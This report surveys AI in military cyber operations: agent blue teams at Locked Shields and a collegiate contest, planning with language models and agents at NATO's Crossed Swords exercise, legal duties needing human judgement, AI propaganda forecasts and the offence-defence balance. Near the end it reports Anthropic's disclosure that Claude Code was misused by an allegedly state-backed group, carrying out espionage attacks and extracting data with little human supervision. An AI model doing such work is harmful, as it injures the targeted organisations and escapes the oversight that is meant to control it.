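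In the 2025 talk *Automation of Cyber Defense*, Meier, Francolla and Marvet, members of the same group, presented early versions of an AI-driven blue team running on a simulated network. They intended it to support human defenders or operate independently. Dimitri Francolla, a student at ETH Zurich, was developing an LLM-driven tool that detects attacks in network traffic and responds to them.

The Joint AI Research Team, whose members include armasuisse, the centre and the Netherlands Defence Academy, brought AI agents to the rehearsal for Locked Shields on 25 and 26 March 2026. It was one of 16 blue teams listed by USTP (2026), an Austrian university that also competed. The teams faced about 6,000 attacks. A joint team from the University of Tartu and the Estonian Defence League won for the second year running, according to the University of Tartu (2026).

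Pihelgas, who took part with the AI team, described the experience on the website of Dynatrace, a software company. He writes that the team used the exercises to explore how agents can sort large numbers of alerts, add background information, identify the incidents most likely to interrupt a service and take over repetitive steps in an investigation. These tasks leave the decisions to people. He gives no score for the agents and does not compare them with human analysts, so his account is not evidence of how well they defend a network.

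In one experiment, several machines had the same vulnerability, and each agent found it independently, at slightly different times. Pihelgas believes that sharing information could have made detection across the network much faster. The situational awareness database in the 2021 design was meant to let agents share information in this way. He expects the next step to be several specialised agents working together, for example one for detection, one for log analysis and one for advice on repairs.

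Pihelgas also considers blocking attackers' addresses less effective than it used to be, because many attacks now come from rented cloud computers and attackers can change addresses quickly or rebuild their systems within minutes. Blocking a command-and-control server was one of the main responses in Meier and colleagues' example. An automated team that relied on this response could block an address within seconds, but the attacker could soon switch to another, so repairing the vulnerable machine is more valuable than blocking one address.

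Alias Robotics' *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026) describes how the company used its own LLMs and agent software to run "semi-autonomous" defences at Locked Shields 2026. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and "semi-autonomous" could mean anything from drafting commands for a person to approve to acting alone on most alerts.

A student contest in the United States, unconnected with the centre, came closer to a blue team without people. qweary (2026), in *When the Swarm Met the Swarm*, describes the regional finals of the WRCCDC, a collegiate cyber defence competition, on 27 and 28 March. Two research fellows at Anthropic entered a blue team of 30 to 40 agents running on Claude, the company's model. The agents defended the same systems and received the same additional tasks as the student teams, and the organisers scored and ranked them in the same way. qweary, a member of the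 red team that attacked them, believes this was the first all-AI blue team in a live, officially sanctioned competition. The entry came from the model's developer, but an opponent wrote the account, which makes it more independent than a vendor's report.

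## AI in offensive and information operations, and forecasts of who gains

A language model that can find flaws in code and write commands is as useful to attackers as to the defenders Dijk and colleagues had in mind. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, officers who teach at the Netherlands Defence Academy, examined offensive use at CyCon in 2025 and summarised their first findings in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025). Neither works for the centre, but they are the main contributors to a chapter on the subject for a book under its auspices.

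Pouw and Pijpers define an offensive cyber operation as a military operation that one side starts on its own initiative to manipulate, disrupt or destroy an opponent's hardware, software, data or online identities. AI could help with most of the work. In training, it can simulate an opponent who adapts. In planning, it can rank targets, compare courses of action and estimate the effects on civilians, leaving the decisions to people. It can also speed up slow tasks such as searching for vulnerabilities, or let malicious software adapt to a network's defences without an operator. Pouw and Pijpers consider coordinated swarms of such software more theoretical. They don't measure how much time or labour any of these uses would save.

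Pouw and Pijpers also helped organise a workshop in November 2025, which Klaudia Klonowska of Sciences Po describes in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026). Participants expected AI to make attacks harder to detect, more numerous and possible for more groups. They also expected AI to spread faster in cyber operations than in drones or other weapons, because cyber operations don't require adapting a machine to physical surroundings.

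Some argued that AI changes the degree of the threat but not its kind, since cyber operations can still have only the effects they could have before. Others replied that the number of attacks might soon exceed states' capacity to fix their vulnerabilities. Both could be right, because a tenfold increase in familiar attacks might overwhelm defenders without requiring new law.

### Legal duties that need human judgement

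Pouw and Pijpers argue that many of the legal problems blamed on AI have other causes. The law of armed conflict uses deliberately abstract terms, such as "excessive" harm to civilians, which were hard to apply long before AI. Cyberspace adds difficulties because soldiers and civilians share much of its infrastructure and an attack may disable a system without physically damaging it. The opacity of many AI systems is also a problem for drones. Pouw and Pijpers attribute the remaining problems to the combination of abstract law, cyberspace and opaque AI, and above all to the speed and scale at which AI can operate.

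The duties most at risk are in Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Before an attack, a military must verify that its target is military, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Verification is already difficult in cyberspace because a server may show no sign of who uses it or what they use it for.

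The protocol assigns these precautions to "those who plan and decide upon an attack". Pouw and Pijpers find that people are generally involved in planning, but that their oversight weakens during target selection, execution and monitoring. Malicious software that picks further targets as it spreads does so after the planners have finished their assessment. A legal review of a new weapon has a similar limitation, because a system that adapts may behave differently after the review.

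Pouw and Pijpers illustrate the problem with two allies that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware disables military systems without human intervention, and the effects spread to civilian systems, with severe consequences for the population. State A considers this an "attack" in the legal sense, so it must follow the rules on verification and proportionality. State B considers itself free of those rules because nothing was physically destroyed, although it still has a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Pouw and Pijpers worry that states will design AI operations to stay just below the threshold for an attack. This problem is older than AI, but software that can cause widespread disruption without physical damage makes it more serious.

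Speed creates a further difficulty because the law requires only feasible precautions, and a commander with less time can take fewer of them. Klonowska reports that in a fast operation it may therefore be reasonable to rely on an AI system's output without checking it. But people may also skip the check out of habit when they do have time, and the available tests often cannot show how reliable an AI system is. A military that chose to operate at machine speed could also end up with lighter duties than a slower one, which would reward it for giving up oversight.

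Companies' engineers may also lose their protection from attack, because civilians lose it while they take a direct part in hostilities. Some workshop participants thought an engineer deployed with a military unit would lose it only while changing or retraining an AI system. Others thought the engineer would lose it for as long as they were available to update the system, which could mean the whole length of a contract.

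Human approval also limits how much time AI can save. In *Cyber Threats and NATO 2030* (Ertan, Floyd and colleagues, 2020), the first of the centre's two forecast volumes, Franz-Stefan Gady and Alexander Stronell describe how cyber operators in US operations against Islamic State had to put each target through a second round of vetting after the responsible command had approved it. Gady and Stronell presume that this made fleeting targets harder to attack. They want AI to help commanders coordinate cyber and physical strikes by 2030, but faster planning would not have removed the second round of vetting.

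### AI at Crossed Swords

The centre's own experiments began with planning. John William Dall and Peter Hladky, the centre staff who directed Crossed Swords in 2025, describe the first experiment in a slide presentation, *Exercise Crossed Swords*. They installed openly available LLMs on their own server, which had limited computing power. The exercise and its documents were unclassified.

The models used retrieval-augmented generation. When a planner asks a question, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, so the answer can draw on material that was not in the model's training data. The collection for Crossed Swords included the exercise scenario, descriptions of the fictional countries, NATO's planning directive and its doctrine for cyber operations. Participants planned first without AI and then with it.

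According to Dall and Hladky, the models produced results in seconds that would have taken several hours to compile. Planners still needed expertise to ask useful questions, check the answers for errors and notice what was missing. The two organisers describe the system as decision support with a human in the loop.

They give no error rates and don't compare the finished plans. The hours they mention are for compiling the material, so the real time saved depends on how long an expert needs to check it. The order of the experiment would also complicate any measurement, because planners would probably do better the second time they worked on the scenario, even without AI. Crossed Swords has two cyber headquarters, so a fairer test could give AI to one first and to the other in a later task.

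Dall and Hladky expect experts' knowledge to move gradually to AI agents, which would make the ability to question and criticise the agents' output more important. It is unclear how future planners would acquire that ability, since today's experts learned to spot gaps in plans partly by compiling plans themselves.

The 2026 exercise went further by including AI agents and Daybreak, an OpenAI product, in the training for offensive operations, as Kovacs reported. It ran from 2 to 6 November with more than 250 participants, according to Teige (2026), in *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, writes that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month.

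This is a considerable change from 2025. Staff take every action themselves when a model only answers questions about doctrine, but control over an agent depends on what its operators allow it to do and when it must stop for approval. Teige describes the exercise as a test of how AI changes cyber operations and of the human decisions needed to keep them under control. The deployment of agents is not evidence that they did the job better than people, or that the operators could have managed without OpenAI.

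### Information operations

The centre has done little work on AI in information operations, which try to change what an audience believes or does. Pouw and Pijpers leave the subject out of their analysis, and the forecast volumes cover it alongside many other technologies. NATO also has a separate accredited centre for strategic communications in Riga, which publishes its own studies.

Researchers who do discuss information operations expect AI to change the volume and speed of propaganda first. Piret Pernik, a researcher at the centre, edited the second forecast volume, *Cyberspace Strategic Outlook 2030*, and contributed a chapter on technology and other drivers of change. In that chapter, Pernik (2022) takes up an idea that Kim Hartmann and Keir Giles presented at CyCon in 2020. An automated campaign could detect rising interest in a person or topic and immediately produce a coordinated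 response, such as counter-arguments, false news or abuse. Human operators would need time to notice the trend and write the material.

Simona Soare and Joe Burton, two outside academics, wrote a chapter of the 2020 volume on smart cities, where connected sensors and software run public services. Their main concern is tailored propaganda. They argue that a foreign government needs only off-the-shelf algorithms to analyse residents' social media posts, identify which issues anger them and direct different messages at different groups. This would make such propaganda cheaper, although they do not estimate by how much.

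In the same volume, Jacopo Bellasio and Erik Silfversten of the research institute RAND Europe focus on fabricated media. They cite software that can replace a speaker's face during a live video call or change the words in a recording. They warn that opponents could use it to falsify messages from commanders or turn the local population against a NATO operation. They also expect automated social media accounts to become harder to tell apart from people.

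Soare and Burton combine several of these dangers in a fictional attack on Megalopolinn, a city of ten million, in February 2030. A cyber attack cuts off water and electricity for half the population. A video then spreads in which the mayor appears to mock the residents' desperation, while other fabricated videos attack the government, the EU and NATO. National law prevents the authorities from removing the videos quickly, and riots break out. The timing matters because people without water have good reason to be angry and little opportunity to check a video. The scenario also fits research they cite, in which fabricated media are expected to appear mostly at chosen moments such as a crisis.

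None of this evidence measures whether AI-made material changes what people believe. It consists of software demonstrations, other people's forecasts and a fictional city. Pernik observes that by 2022 automated accounts and fabricated videos existed but had not had the devastating effect on societies that some experts had predicted. She wrote before ChatGPT's release, so her observation is weak evidence about the effect of today's models. She also expects volunteer investigators, such as the group Bellingcat, to help expose false material.

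Klonowska reports a more recent case in which a North Korean group allegedly used ChatGPT to create fake images of South Korean government and military identity cards. The group used them to deceive researchers, human rights activists and journalists into giving up sensitive information. This is good evidence that attackers find fabricated images useful, but the group's aim was to steal information from selected people, not to change public opinion.

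### Who gains

The two forecast volumes contain several claims relevant to whether technology makes it easier and cheaper to attack or to defend (the offence–defence balance). Most of these claims are about new technology in general, with AI as one part.

| Authors | Claim | Reasoning | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellasio and Silfversten | New technologies will add to attackers' existing advantage | Attackers face less regulation, fewer ethical limits and less testing, and run little risk of being identified | 2020–2030 |
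| Soare and Burton | Automated tools could repeat a successful attack on one smart city against many others | Cities increasingly share the same software and equipment | The decade from 2020 |
| Pernik | Hostile states could plausibly use autonomous agents to attack, so NATO will need autonomous defenders | Networks are too fast and complex for the few human defenders available | 2030–2040 |
| Pernik, summarising a US Army forecast | Slower technological change would favour defence between equally strong powers | Defenders would have time to develop countermeasures | 2035–2050 |

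Pernik also expects some advances to help both sides equally. Her example is sensors that use AI to analyse what they detect on the battlefield and send only the results to headquarters.

Bellasio and Silfversten make the clearest prediction in favour of attackers, but they state that their chapter does not discuss how new technologies would affect defence or how defenders could reduce the threats. Their reasoning about constraints is still persuasive. A NATO military has to test its software and respect Article 57, while a criminal group can release a tool that works only some of the time. Allied governments also differ on the law and ethics of offensive cyber operations, as James Black and Alice Lynch note in the same volume, and this slows agreement on common rules.

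Mistakes also do less harm to attackers than to defenders. An attacker whose AI fails against one company can try another, while a defender whose AI blocks the wrong machine interrupts its own services, a risk that also affected the design of automated blue teams. This advantage is greatest for attackers who don't care what they damage, since spies who want to stay unnoticed and militaries that want to hit only one target also have reason to avoid errors.

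In 2020, Bellasio and Silfversten wrote that nobody had yet observed attackers using AI to automate cyber attacks. This was out of date by 13 November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state had misused Claude Code, its AI programming tool, for espionage. The group had selected the targets in advance, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In the passages Klonowska quotes, Anthropic says that the AI carried out the attacks itself, extracted private data and sorted it by intelligence value, with little human supervision.

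The campaign confirms the forecast that attackers would adopt AI within the decade. It also came about four years before Pernik thought hostile states might plausibly use autonomous agents. The operation was not fully autonomous, since people still chose the targets, but her estimate now looks too slow. Pernik opens her chapter by warning of the opposite error, that forecasters often overestimate the pace of technology, and gives the expectation of general AI as an example.

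One campaign cannot show that attackers gained more than defenders. That would require comparing similar attacks with and without AI, against defenders who also had AI. Because the attackers were allegedly backed by a state, the campaign also does not test Pernik's view that lone hackers will lack the skills and resources to endanger NATO, or the workshop participants' expectation that AI would make attacks accessible to more groups.

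Anthropic's report also points to an advantage for defenders that the two forecast volumes do not cover. The attackers depended on a company's service, so the company was able to discover the misuse and warn others. An attacker running an openly available model on a private server, as the organisers of Crossed Swords did for planning, would not be exposed in this way. This advantage therefore depends partly on how far the best openly available models lag behind the commercial ones.

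In the US Army forecast that Pernik summarises, slow progress in AI favours defenders, while rapid progress favours attackers until countermeasures catch up. AI has advanced quickly since 2022, so by this reasoning attackers should gain for now. But this assumes that attackers adopt each advance first, and defenders can adopt it soon after. Pihelgas and his colleagues took AI agents into the Locked Shields rehearsal four months after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign.
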